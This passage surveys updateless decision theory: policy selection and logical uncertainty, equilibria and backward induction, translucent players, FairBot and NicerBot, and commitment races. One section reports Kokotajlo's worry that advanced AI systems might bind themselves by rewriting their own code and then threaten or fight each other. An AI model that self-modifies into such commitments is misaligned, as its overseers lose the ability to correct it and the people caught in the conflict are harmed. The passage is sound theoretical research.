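Even where policy selection works, someone has to choose f(n). Suppose that working out the digit of pi in the mugging takes 10,000 steps. If the agent chooses its policy after 1,000 steps, it may have sensible beliefs about Omega and still give each parity a probability of 1/2, so it pays. After 50,000 steps it knows that the digit is even, and it refuses. After ten steps, a rich trader might still be holding the price of "even" at 95 cents. Paying would then appear to have an expected value of 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, and the agent would refuse for a bad reason.

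The right number depends on how hard the digit is, which the agent doesn't know in advance. If f(n) grows more slowly, the method handles easier digits, but the agent chooses with cruder beliefs and takes longer to reach good policies. Demski calls his method "just a dirty trick" for this reason. He looked for a principle for finding the point where the agent has sensible beliefs but doesn't yet know the crucial fact, and he found none.

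In one of his examples, there may be no such point. Someone builds an agent to plant flowers, and switches it on only after checking that it will predictably plant them. The agent would prefer not to plant, but would rather plant than never have existed. To see that planting is worthwhile, it has to choose its policy before it has worked out that it exists. If it starts with data from its own sensors, it may never be able to do this.

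A commenter suggested adding more stages, so that the agent uses its beliefs at f(f(n)) to decide how to use its beliefs at f(n), and uses those to decide how to use its final beliefs. A later reply pointed out that extra stages give the agent more chances to avoid learning something harmful, but also make it rely on even cruder beliefs for the first decision. The reply argued that the problem has no general solution, because the agent would have to know which information to avoid before having thought about it. It said we can hope at most for a rule that works well in the kind of world we live in.

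*Essential Miscellanea*, a 2024 post by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, shows what an agent can gain by thinking before it chooses. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, one worth $10 and the other worth nothing, and it can't yet tell which is which. It expects $5 if it chooses now and $10 if it first works out which is which. In general, the expected value of the best action after thinking is at least as high as the expected value of the action that looks best now.

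The argument assumes that the actions don't lose value if the agent waits. Diffractor notes that this assumption can fail against a fairly simple opponent that can see a commitment the agent makes now but can't work out what the agent will do after more thought. The predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor is such an opponent. The assumption also fails if the agent expects its later estimates to be wrong in some predictable way. So the agent should think for longer unless it has a specific reason not to, but recognising such a reason also takes thought.

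### Counterfactual mugging with evidence

Demski and colleagues want to avoid a fixed f(n). In their view, an updateless agent should behave as if it had learned from its calculations whenever nothing elsewhere depends on what it would have done had the results been different. They model this on the biased-coin version of counterfactual mugging, in which sample flips come before the one that counts. After k heads in k flips, the agent gives the next flip a (k + 1)/(k + 2) probability of landing heads.

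If Omega considers only the sample the agent really saw, the agent should pay while the chance of heads is below 10/11. Nine heads in a row bring it to exactly that level:

| Sample | Chance of heads next | Value of paying | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 heads in 8 flips | 9/10 | $1.00 | Pay |
| 9 heads in 9 flips | 10/11 | $0 | Either |
| 10 heads in 10 flips | 11/12 | −$0.83 | Refuse |

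If Omega instead averages over every sample the agent might have seen, the chance of the prize on tails equals the total probability that the agent would pay. Let s be the probability of one particular sample. If the agent also pays after that sample, its chance of the prize rises by s whenever the coin lands tails. Before any flips, tails has a probability of 1/2, so the expected gain is 0.5 × $100 × s, or $50s. The expected cost is at most $10s, even if the sample makes heads certain. The agent should therefore pay after every sample, including ten heads in ten flips.

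The agent uses the same bad prior in both versions, but in the first the prior does little harm because the agent can let the evidence override it. Demski and colleagues want this to hold when the evidence is the agent's own calculations. A rich trader's early opinion about a digit would then matter only if some other branch depended on what the agent did with it.

They don't yet know how to do this. It is clear what else the agent might have seen when the observations are sample flips, but it is not obvious what plays the part of a sample when they are the results of calculations.

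### Treating beliefs as observations

Demski and colleagues treat the agent's entire set of beliefs as the observation, so a policy gives an action for every set of beliefs the agent might come to have. A list of proved statements would leave out the guesses and partial inferences that also change an agent's beliefs.

In logical induction, a policy that depends on the results of thinking runs into a problem of size. At any step, the market has prices for a limited number of statements, and a sentence that lists all of tomorrow's prices is far longer than any of them. Even if the market had only 1,000 statements, each priced to the nearest cent, the number of possible price lists would have more than 2,000 digits. UDT 1.0 requires the expected utility supposing that the agent takes a certain action on a certain price list, and the market has never priced a statement that long.

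Eisenstat has proposed a modification, Bayesian Logical Induction, that fills in probabilities for these long sentences. It relies mainly on two rules. First, supposing that tomorrow's price list is Q, the agent gives each statement its price in Q. Second, today's price for a statement must be the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by how likely each list is. For instance, a statement priced at 50 cents today might be equally likely to cost 80 or 20 cents tomorrow. Each price change is then an ordinary case of conditioning on an observation, so the agent has a prior to go back to.

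However, the rules leave too much open. An agent that is certain tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's also satisfies them. It would have given any change a probability of zero. Demski and colleagues regard the proposal as incomplete for this reason.

Even with good probabilities for price lists, the agent would need to know what follows from its response to each one. Demski and colleagues suggest two further requirements. One is that the expectation of a sum should equal the sum of the expectations. The other, from Martín Soto, is that an agent confident of a general statement should be equally confident of each instance, however long the instance is. An agent that had learned that paying Omega is usually worthwhile could then apply this to a price list it had never considered. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these requirements would allow UDT 1.0 to work with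 logical uncertainty, but as of 2025 they had no proof. Demski and Soto worked out one version in 2023 but judged it not very good.

An earlier attempt used universal inductors, which are roughly logical inductors that receive no proved statements. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains that the attempt failed because the agent was updateless about which logical theory was true, but not about the results of its calculations.

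### Plannable and unplanned observations

Diffractor explains the difficulty by dividing observations into plannable and unplanned ones. An agent can list plannable observations in advance and choose a response to each, as the walker did with rain and sun. Unplanned observations are results the agent gets while thinking, such as an estimate of how much one response affects another branch. The agent needs these estimates to compare its plans, so it reacts to them before it has a plan.

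The agent could try to plan for these results too, by adding an entry to its policy for every estimate it might reach. But to fill in those entries, it would have to estimate the consequences of responding to each estimate, and the policy would have no entries for these new estimates.

In Diffractor's own algorithm, UDT1.01, the agent uses its current beliefs to judge what its action will cause. For effects on branches that didn't happen, it uses the beliefs of its most recent earlier self that didn't yet know which branch it was in, so there is no single cutoff like f(n). In the mugging with the digit of pi, that self would be the agent just before it worked out the digit, with all its other thinking intact. The algorithm uses this self because an earlier one would have been happy to wait until it knew more, and a later one would already have stopped caring about the other branch. An agent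 can also override an old plan if the direct effects turn out to be much larger than its earlier self expected.

This answer is more appealing than a fixed f(n) because it lets the agent use nearly everything it has learned. But it rests on strong assumptions, and Diffractor has not managed to combine the algorithm with a logical inductor. One obstacle is again the number of questions. If the agent sees one of two possible signals each day for ten days, there are about a thousand possible situations on the last day, and about a million pairs of situations that might affect each other. Diffractor reduces the million to roughly a thousand by having the agent estimate only how its response in each situation affects its overall expected utility, without tracing where the effect occurs. But the number still doubles with every extra day, and an inductor can list prices for far fewer statements.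 *Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, the next post in the series, considers an inductor that works out such beliefs only when the agent asks for them.

Infra-Bayesianism already provides a way to update on plannable observations without abandoning earlier plans. In this theory, an agent considers a set of possible environments and prepares for the worst of them. After an observation, the agent keeps its revised probabilities, along with a record of how likely the observation was and how much utility it expected from the branches that didn't happen. According to Diffractor, this is enough for the later agent to agree with the earlier one about what to do.

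The learning agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* works this way. At every step it calculates the worst-case value of each policy on a list, draws an action from the best one, and updates on what it then sees. The list is short enough for the agent to finish every calculation before it acts. The agent is uncertain about its environment, but it never has to choose a policy while unsure of the results of its own calculations.

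## What do plans for unreached situations do in game theory?

Another player, like a predictor, can make an agent's payoff depend on what it would do in a situation that never arises. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and game theorists call a policy a strategy. In a sequential game, where the players move in turn, a strategy gives a move for every position where a player might have to move, including positions that the strategy prevents. Suppose Ann can stop a game on her first turn, and gets a second turn only if she and Bob both continue. "Stop on the first turn and continue on the second" is a complete strategy, even though Ann never gets a second turn if she follows it.

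The unused part of a strategy matters because the other players respond to it. Bob's best move may depend on what Ann would do on her second turn, and Ann's first move may depend on what Bob would do. As with the two buttons, the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if no player could gain by changing only their own strategy.

### The entry game

An incumbent firm has a market to itself, and a second firm decides whether to enter. If it enters, the incumbent can fight by cutting prices or accommodate it by sharing the market. Each cell gives the entrant's payoff first:

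| | Incumbent would fight | Incumbent would accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

This game has two equilibria in pure strategies, meaning neither player randomises. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. In the other, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight. In this second equilibrium, the entrant can't gain by entering, since it would get −1 instead of 0. The incumbent can't gain by changing its plan, since it gets 2 as long as the entrant stays out.

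The second equilibrium depends on a planned fight that never happens. The branch formula multiplies the value of the incumbent's response to entry by the probability of entry. When that probability is zero, a costly response and a sensible one both contribute zero, so the equilibrium test can't distinguish between them.

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, subgame perfection. A subgame is the part of a game that begins at one position and includes everything that could follow. Selten required the strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, whether or not play reaches it. After entry, the incumbent gets 1 by accommodating and −1 by fighting, so a strategy of fighting fails the test, and only the equilibrium with entry remains. One can find it by backward induction, working out the best move at the last position, then at the position before it, and so on back to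 the start.

In 1975 Selten added a test based on small mistakes. Suppose an entrant that intends to stay out enters by accident with probability δ. The incumbent then expects 2(1 − δ) − δ = 2 − 3δ from a strategy of fighting and 2(1 − δ) + δ = 2 − δ from a strategy of accommodating. Accommodating is better by 2δ, however small δ is.

### Threatening in advance

Under subgame perfection, the incumbent chooses as an updateful agent would, by comparing 1 from accommodating with −1 from fighting once the entrant has arrived. An incumbent that could bind itself in advance would compare policies instead. If the entrant knows the policy and responds to it, a policy of fighting keeps the entrant out and is worth 2, while a policy of accommodating lets it in and is worth 1, so the incumbent should bind itself to fight.

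The gain disappears if the entrant doesn't know the policy. Suppose the entrant discovers it with probability k, and otherwise assumes the incumbent will accommodate and enters. A policy of fighting then has an expected payoff of 2k − (1 − k) = 3k − 1. Accommodating yields 1 whether or not the entrant knows the policy, so fighting is the better policy only if k is above 2/3. At k = 0.9 its expected payoff is 1.7, but one time in ten the entrant doesn't know about the threat, and the incumbent has to fight and get −1 when accommodating would have yielded 1. The incumbent would also get −1 against an entrant that had committed itself to entering regardless.

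The incumbent does better with a milder threat. If it would fight with probability q, an entrant that knows this expects a payoff of 1 − 2q from entering, so any q above one half keeps that entrant out. With q barely above one half, entry by an uninformed entrant lowers the incumbent's payoff much less, and the incumbent's average payoff at k = 0.9 rises to about 1.8.

The incumbent therefore faces the same question as the agent that may receive money. If entry has nothing to do with the incumbent's policy, the case is like the original happy dance, and fighting only lowers its payoff. If the entrant reads the policy, the case is closer to the transparent boxes. An incumbent that evaluated its responses by material conditionals would confuse the two cases. Suppose it thinks entry has a probability of 1/2 and expects to accommodate entry nine times out of ten. Conditioning on "no entry, or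 I fight" lowers the probability of entry to 1/11, so fighting appears to be worth 1.73 and accommodating 1.53. If the entrant knows nothing about the policy, the true values are 0.5 and 1.5.

### What should a player think after a surprise?

Backward induction assumes that players would choose well at every position, including positions that only a mistake could bring about. Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, use a short game to show why this is controversial. Ann and Bob always receive equal payoffs:

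| Turn | Player | Each gets, if the player stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 2 |
| 2 | Bob | 1 |
| 3 | Ann | 0 |
| Nobody stops | | 3 |

Ann would continue on turn 3, since 3 is more than 0. Bob would expect this and continue on turn 2, so Ann should continue on turn 1, and both get 3.

Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that, in games where players see all earlier moves, they must reach this kind of outcome if their rationality is common knowledge. Rationality is common knowledge when everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Robert Stalnaker then proved that common knowledge of rationality doesn't imply backward induction. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* reports that the two men stated their opposite theorems at a 1998 round table, apparently with the same definitions,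 and that both were right.

Stalnaker's result allows Ann to stop at once in the game above. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann will stop on turn 1, that Bob would stop on turn 2, and that Ann would continue on turn 3. Ann's first move is rational, because continuing would get her 1 instead of 2, and her plan for turn 3 is rational too. The example therefore works only if Bob's plan to stop is also rational.

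Aumann judges Bob's plan to stop by what Bob knows now, which makes it irrational. Bob knows Ann would continue on turn 3, so stopping would get him 1 when he could have 3. But Bob also knows that he won't get a turn. If he did get one, Ann would have just done something he was certain she wouldn't do, and he might no longer trust her to continue on turn 3. Stopping would be his best move if he then thought her chance of continuing was less than 1/3. Stalnaker judges Bob by the beliefs he would have in that situation, and by that standard both players are rational and end up with 2.

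Both evaluate the same statement, "if Bob got a turn, he would choose rationally", but Halpern shows that they read this counterfactual differently. He also identifies an extra condition that restores backward induction under Stalnaker's reading. When a player supposes that play has reached some position, he may not start treating a later move as possible if he had ruled it out. Bob had ruled out Ann's stopping on turn 3, so under this condition he must still rule it out after she surprises him.

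Whether Bob should continue depends on why he thinks Ann did. Stalnaker (1998), in *Belief revision in games*, argues that whether a choice is rational depends on both the player's beliefs and their policy for revising them after a surprise. Attributing surprises to Selten's small mistakes is one such policy. If Bob thinks that Ann's hand slipped, and that slips on different turns are unrelated, he continues because he still expects her to continue on turn 3. He also continues if he thinks she acted on purpose. Continuing and then stopping could get Ann at most 1, so a rational Ann would give up the 2 only if she was aiming for 3. Bob stops only if he takes her move as a sign that she may act against her own interests again.

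Pacuit and Roy describe a version of the second explanation as the dominant view of when backward induction holds. Players need a "strong" belief in each other's rationality, one they keep until they see something that contradicts it, and this has to be common among them. That view works well here, where the surprising move has an obvious good reason. Rosenthal's centipede game is harder:

| Turn | Player | Ann gets, if the player stops | Bob gets |
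|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Bob | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Ann | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Bob | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | | 6 | 5 |

A player who stops gets 1 more than if the other player stops on the next turn, so backward induction has Ann stop on turn 1. Yet both would do better if she stopped on turn 3. Suppose she continues on turn 1. If Bob then thinks the chance that she will continue again is above 1/3, he should continue too, because he expects more than the 4 he would get by stopping. Ann can then stop on turn 3 and get 4. Her "irrational" first move leaves her better off if she is right about how Bob will interpret it. The economist Ken Binmore had argued since 1987 that rational players need not follow backward induction after a deviation, and he objected to Aumann's theorem for this reason.

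Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, considers such objections unsound, but he also offers a proof that avoids them. It assumes common knowledge only of what he calls material rationality, meaning that players choose rationally at the positions they actually reach, and it assumes nothing about whether they would be rational at positions they never reach. Aumann considers every course of play consistent with this knowledge and takes the latest turn that any of them reaches. If that is turn 3, Bob knows on turn 2 that Ann is about to stop and leave him with 3, so he should have stopped and taken 4. The same argument rules out every turn after the first.

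Material rationality is a material conditional, "either Bob gets no turn, or he chooses rationally". Bob satisfies it whenever he gets no turn, however foolish his plan. This causes no problem in the centipede game, but in the three-turn game Ann can stop on turn 1 because Bob would foolishly stop on turn 2, and both players still count as materially rational. Ruling this out requires a claim about what Bob would do if he got a turn, which is the counterpart of an observation counterfactual.

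Aumann's theorems also give Bob little help if the surprise does occur, because they describe play only when the players have common knowledge of rationality. Knowledge can't be false, so players with this common knowledge would never see a move that contradicts their rationality. Once Bob sees one, he learns that the assumption has failed, and he still has to decide what to do.

In *Rational play in games*, Bonanno avoids the counterfactuals by describing only what players do and what they believe at the positions they reach. Each player forms beliefs before choosing, and these don't include a prediction of the player's own choice. On this approach, an entrant that stays out because it expects a fight is rational, even if the incumbent would have accommodated it. If the entrant is wrong, it never finds out, just as an agent that never takes both transparent boxes never learns what would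 happen if it did.

### Players who might notice a change of plan

In an ordinary equilibrium test, a player supposes that she changes her strategy while everyone else's stays the same. Halpern and Pass (2013) drop this assumption in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*. A translucent player thinks others might notice if she changed her strategy, and change theirs in response.

Their example is a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect. Each of two firms decides whether to sue the other. Suing earns a firm r, and being sued costs it a larger amount, p:

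| | Other firm doesn't sue | Other firm sues |
|---|---|---|
| Don't sue | 0 | −p |
| Sue | r | r − p |

If the other firm's choice is fixed, suing always adds r, so both sue and get r − p. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. Suppose a firm expects the other not to sue, but thinks that if it decided to sue, the other would find out and sue too with probability ε. Suing is then worth r − εp and holding back is worth 0, so holding back is better if εp is greater than r.

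With r at 5 and p at 100, suing has a negative expected value if the probability of a leak is even slightly above 5 percent. At 10 percent, the expected value is 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5. Halpern and Pass add that two countries might both gain by spying on each other. With other payoffs, detection must be more likely to deter defection. In Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If a cooperator would notice the other player's defection with probability ε and defect in response, defecting has an expected value of 3(1 − ε) + ε = 3 − 2ε, so cooperating is better only if ε is greater than one half.

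Translucency allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. If one firm expects the other to sue no matter what, it should sue too. Halpern and Pass work out which strategies remain possible when players may hold any beliefs about how others would react, provided each believes that the others would still be rational, and that the others believe the same in turn. They rule out a strategy only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. This test rules out neither suing nor not suing, but in other games it can leave only one strategy. Suppose two players each name a whole number from 1 to 10. Both receive the lower number, and whoever named the higher one gets an extra 0.5. Naming 1 gets at most 1, while any other number gets at least 1.5, so no rational player names 1. With 1 gone, the same reasoning eliminates 2, and eventually only 10 is left.

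The condition ε > r/p has the same form as Sjölander's condition for Newcomb's problem. In both cases, and in the happy dance when money is tied to the policy, the agent accepts a small certain loss to improve the odds of a much larger payoff.

A leak links the two firms' decisions causally, but decisions can also be correlated without either influencing the other. If a firm's decision to sue leaks, it provokes the other firm, so even an agent that considers only what its choice causes has a reason to hold back. Suppose instead that nothing can leak, but the two directors went to the same business school and tend to think alike. One director's decision is then evidence about the other's without influencing it, just as dancing was evidence of inheriting money because the same upbringing led to both. An EDT director might cooperate for this reason, while a CDT director would sue.

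Many game theorists reject the second kind of reasoning. They hold that because the players choose independently, a player who supposes that she acts differently must keep the same beliefs about what the others are doing. Bonanno questions whether a player who violates this requirement must be irrational, since theorists readily accept that a third player may expect two business-school graduates to act alike even though neither affects the other. Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, also says that causal independence between two players doesn't limit what a third party may infer about one's choice from the other's. Bonanno concludes that a player who expects her opponent's choice to match her own may hold a far-fetched belief, but not necessarily an irrational one. However, the third party is only predicting, while the player is choosing, so the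 comparison doesn't settle whether she should treat her own choice as evidence.

Translucency also changes the entry game. Suppose the entrant is staying out because the incumbent would fight. If the incumbent switched to a policy of accommodating, the entrant would notice with probability ε and enter, so the incumbent's expected payoff would fall from 2 to 2 − ε. The threat to fight, which was previously no better than accommodating, is now strictly better, as long as the entrant never enters by mistake. Selten's slips make the threat less attractive. If an entrant that means to stay out enters by accident 1 percent of the time, the expected payoff is 1.97 from fighting and 1.99 − 0.99ε from accommodating. The incumbent then does better by keeping the threat only if the entrant has more than about a 2 percent chance of noticing that it has been dropped.

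The incumbent still needs a way to determine ε. Halpern and Pass considered modelling the leaks as moves in a larger game, but then someone would have to supply the probability of each leak, and the players could keep reacting to each other's reactions without end. Instead, they give each player a function from possible changes of strategy to the situation that would result, without fixing what those situations are. The function specifies what the player should suppose, much as a value for d did in the happy dance, but she has to work out the function from what she knows about the other players.

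## Can agents that all choose policies in advance coordinate?

An updateless agent in a game has to work out how the other players would react to its policy. This is harder if they are updateless too, because each wants to choose its policy without reacting to anyone else's. Researchers had three reasons to hope that such agents would cooperate anyway. All three apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player again gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

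One hope was that agents could choose policies that reward others for cooperating. If Ann can see or predict Bob's choice, she can adopt a policy of cooperating only if he does. Once Bob knows this, he expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so he cooperates. But Ann can get more by cooperating only 51 percent of the time when he cooperates. Bob then expects 1.02 from cooperating, which is still slightly better than 1, and Ann expects 2.49.

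Another hope was that similar agents' choices would be correlated. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will make the same choice as her with probability c. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 2c and defecting is worth c + 3(1 − c) = 3 − 2c, so she cooperates if c is above 3/4. Bob doesn't have to know her policy, but she needs good reason to think they are that similar.

Finally, programs that reason about each other might prove that they will both cooperate. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots play each other, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. Löb's theorem, which kept an agent off the troll's bridge, then implies that such a proof exists, so they do cooperate. Researchers call this a Löbian handshake. Each program needs access to the other's source code.

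### A game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, the players also disagree about which equilibrium they want. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Ann's payoff comes first:

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Ann goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The game has two equilibria in pure strategies. In each, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the equilibrium where the other swerves.

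Suppose Bob finds out Ann's policy and then picks his best response. If her policy is never to swerve, he gets −1 by swerving and −10 by going straight, so he swerves and she gets 1. An updateless Ann therefore beats an updateful Bob. But if Bob is updateless too and reasons as she does, both go straight and each gets −10.

Ann may see this danger and still fix her policy. Suppose each driver either fixes a policy of never swerving or waits to see whether the other has done so, and two drivers who both wait will both swerve. If Ann assigns probability q to Bob having fixed his policy, fixing hers has an expected value of (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q and waiting has an expected value of −q, so she should fix hers if q is below 1/10. If each driver thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the other has fixed a policy, each expects 0.45 from never swerving, so both fix their policies and crash.

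### Choosing without looking

Demski argued in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that UDT has no good way to avoid such crashes. He starts with the case UDT handles best, a game with one player who has no logical uncertainty. The player's instances share a prior, so they can all calculate the same best policy and rely on each other to follow it.

Separate agents that choose policies in advance aren't guaranteed to coordinate. If Ann and Bob start with different probabilities for each other's policies, the policy that looks best to Ann may not fit the one that looks best to Bob. In practice people agree about a great deal, but Demski thinks this is because they have spent a long time learning about the same world, and an updateless agent sets that learning aside. He compares this to moral theories in which people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without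 knowing their own place in society. These theories require everyone to be behind the same veil, and people who have set aside what they know can't check that they are.

Agents that use CDT or EDT also often have to choose at the same time as their opponents, but they can use their experience of earlier opponents to guess what the next one will do. An updateless agent can't use this experience when it chooses its policy. Demski compares two updateless agents to people who try to coordinate by writing their decisions on slips of paper, with "no peeking".

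In most accounts, players reach an equilibrium by playing a game many times, in reality or in imagination, and adjusting to what the others do. But repetition changes the game, because players can now reward and punish each other. According to the folk theorem, if players care enough about later rounds, almost any division of the payoffs can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on him. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, Bob might always cooperate while Ann defects in every third round, and each might threaten to defect forever if the other departs from the plan. Ann averages 2.33 a round and Bob averages 1.33. Both do better than the 1 they would get from constant defection, so neither departs.

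Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible, but the players must still choose among many equilibria, some of them bad. Demski concludes that choosing one requires learning, and so updating in some sense, though perhaps only on the results of calculations. He knows of ways to put agents into an equilibrium without learning, but finds them artificial.

He also thinks that choosing policies instead of actions makes the decision harder, because an agent has more options to compare and less time to compare them. Each driver in Chicken has two actions, so Ann has four policies for responding to Bob's action. Bob then has 16 policies for responding to Ann's policy, and Ann has 65,536 for responding to his. An agent has less time because it must settle on its policy early if it wants others to react to it, and the policy must also be simple enough for them to predict.

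Demski presented all this as intuition, not proof. He still thought an agent should be updateless about ordinary facts such as coin tosses, but he was uncomfortable treating them so differently from logical facts.

### FairBot as a grim trigger

FairBot looks like a counterexample, since two FairBots cooperate on their first meeting without any experience of each other. Demski answers that the calculation of what they do resembles a repeated game. One can find FairBot's move by working through a series of imaginary rounds. In each round, a statement counts as provable if it was true in every earlier round. Round 0 has no earlier rounds, so every statement counts as provable there, and FairBot cooperates:

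| Round | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both cooperate | Only FairBot cooperates |
| 1 | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| 2 and later | Both cooperate | Both defect |

FairBot's actual move is the one the rounds settle on. This is the same pattern as the grim-trigger strategy in a repeated game, where a player cooperates until the other defects and then never cooperates again. On Demski's reading, even an agent that relies on logic alone is running a simple learning process, in which it learns from imaginary rounds. He isn't sure how far the analogy goes. If it holds, the handshake has the same problem as repeated games, because a pair of grim triggers is only one equilibrium among many, and the analogy doesn't explain why both players would adopt it.

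### NicerBot

Two years earlier, Demski had suggested a different route to cooperation in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. There, an agent picks a policy after a little thought and applies it to the results of longer thought. Demski guessed that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, such agents might adopt a policy he called NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the probability it assigns to the other player cooperating.

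If two agents each matched their estimate of how likely the other was to cooperate, they could settle at any probability, such as 30 percent. If each adds five percentage points to its estimate, as NicerBot does, they can settle only at full cooperation. This policy also rewards cooperation, since the other player can raise NicerBot's probability of cooperating by raising its own.

Demski noted that a pair of NicerBots is not quite an equilibrium. With the payoffs above, a player who cooperates with probability a against an opponent who cooperates with probability b expects 1 − a + 2b. Suppose Bob uses NicerBot with the extra five points. He always cooperates whether Ann cooperates 100 or 95 percent of the time, but she gets 2 in the first case and 2.05 in the second. So she cooperates slightly less often, and Bob then has reason to change his own policy. But Demski thought it plausible that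 play would stay near full cooperation.

NicerBot needs a good estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating, and its reward works only if the other player knows about the reward. Two agents using policy selection might meet both conditions if they can think for about the same length of time. Demski expected a very different result if they chose their policies after different amounts of thought.

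### Is there a best way to play?

A commenter on Demski's 2019 post replied that no player is best at multiplayer games, because the best strategy depends on who else is playing. Another commenter gave the example of Chicken, where going straight is the best move against a driver who aims for the equilibrium in which he swerves, but the worst against one who aims for the equilibrium in which he goes straight. This bears on Demski's complaint that UDT fails to coordinate, since no decision theory could do well against every opponent.

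Demski agreed that no strategy wins against every opponent. A single agent also has no strategy that is best in every environment, but decision theory can still identify the best strategy given its uncertainty. He finds this fairly satisfying and thinks the theory of Nash equilibrium offers nothing like it. That theory assumes the players somehow know which equilibrium they are in, which is hard to believe when there are several. He wanted an account of games that applies ordinary decision theory, with no special rules for reasoning about other agents. A critic answered that game theory already needs no such rules, since it applies even to lizards that don't reason at all, and that it sets limits on what any decision theory can achieve.

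Another commenter disputed that an agent has to decide early to avoid being bullied. Suppose Bob is a clever driver who would throw away his steering wheel only if he predicted that Ann would then swerve. If Ann would go straight against such a driver, Bob would foresee it and keep his wheel. She can still swerve for a driver who was reckless all along. On this view, further thought protects Ann because it lets her tell the two kinds of driver apart and removes the clever driver's reason to bully her.

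Another participant, not Demski, answered that this would require Ann to be updateless about logic. When she proves that Bob won't swerve, she has to avoid treating it as a fixed fact, and nobody knows how to build an agent that does this in general. The participant said that a human playing Chicken against the commenter's simple proof-based agent could just go straight, expecting the agent to work this out and swerve. Thinking longer could also make Ann too hard to predict, so that she loses chances to cooperate. The commenter replied that the human's confidence depends on assuming that the agent's logic is consistent. Ann's approach, if it works at all, works only against a Bob who predicts her well and knows that she can tell why he became reckless. If Bob takes the same view of her, each may hold out, believing that the other is the bully.

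### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) made the danger of deciding too early better known. Kokotajlo considers agents that care only about the consequences of their actions, not how a situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore gains by committing before it learns of the others' commitments.

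Whether one agent commits "before" another depends on how much each knew about the other when it committed, not on clock time. If Bob works out on Monday that Ann will throw away her steering wheel on Tuesday, and gives way because of that, Ann has in effect moved first. Two agents can also commit without knowing about each other, even years apart, and discover only when they meet that their commitments clash.

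Kokotajlo was mainly worried about advanced AI systems, which might bind themselves by changing their own code. In his example, two such systems resolve early to resist and punish bullies, but they use different theories of fair bargaining. One uses the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

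Such theories can clash. For example, Ann and Bob are dividing 100 units, and Bob can use at most 60. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann 62.5 and Bob 37.5, so each gets 62.5 percent of the most they could get. If Ann is committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Bob to the Nash solution, their claims add up to 112.5. Each then regards the other as a bully and is committed to fighting.

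One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and make wiser commitments. Kokotajlo replied that they would weigh further thought against the advantage of committing first, and that this advantage could lead them to commit while they still knew too little. Another objection is that damaging threats are fairly rare among people. He answered that people find it hard to bind themselves and often have reputations to protect, while an AI system might bind itself easily and think it had few powerful neighbours to impress. He held these views tentatively. He also recalled that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he had been unable to commit to anything.

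*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent can resist this pressure by committing before it simulates its opponent. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw and withdrew that argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

### What should a policy depend on?

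Martín Soto argued in 2024 that these races come from a trade-off that updatelessness doesn't remove. If Ann's action depends on what she learns about Bob, she can respond well to what he does, but he can also steer her by choosing what she will learn. She can prevent this by ignoring what she learns about him, but then she may crash into him. The same trade-off applies to what she learns by thinking, since she may realize after an hour of reflection on Chicken that people like Bob rarely swerve.

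Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, since it can still respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto accepted this, but replied that the past self still has to use its prior to decide which responses should depend on which information. Agents with different priors will decide differently, and their policies may clash. An agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then choosing what to use, because that choice would depend on what it had learned.

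Another proposal is that agents should update on their calculations but not on their observations, so that they never have a reason to stop thinking. In Soto's view, this would work if every agent did it, but one that expected to gain by committing early might refuse, and nobody can be sure that calculations and observations can be sharply separated. He also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem by itself, because as agents get better at finding agreements, they also get better at finding ways to take a larger share.

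### Revising a policy after a new idea

An agent that commits early may also have overlooked something important. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) examines this with a version of Chicken in which one player predicts the other, Alice, and moves first. An ordinary predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice would go straight regardless, but a "crazy" predictor goes straight whatever she would do.

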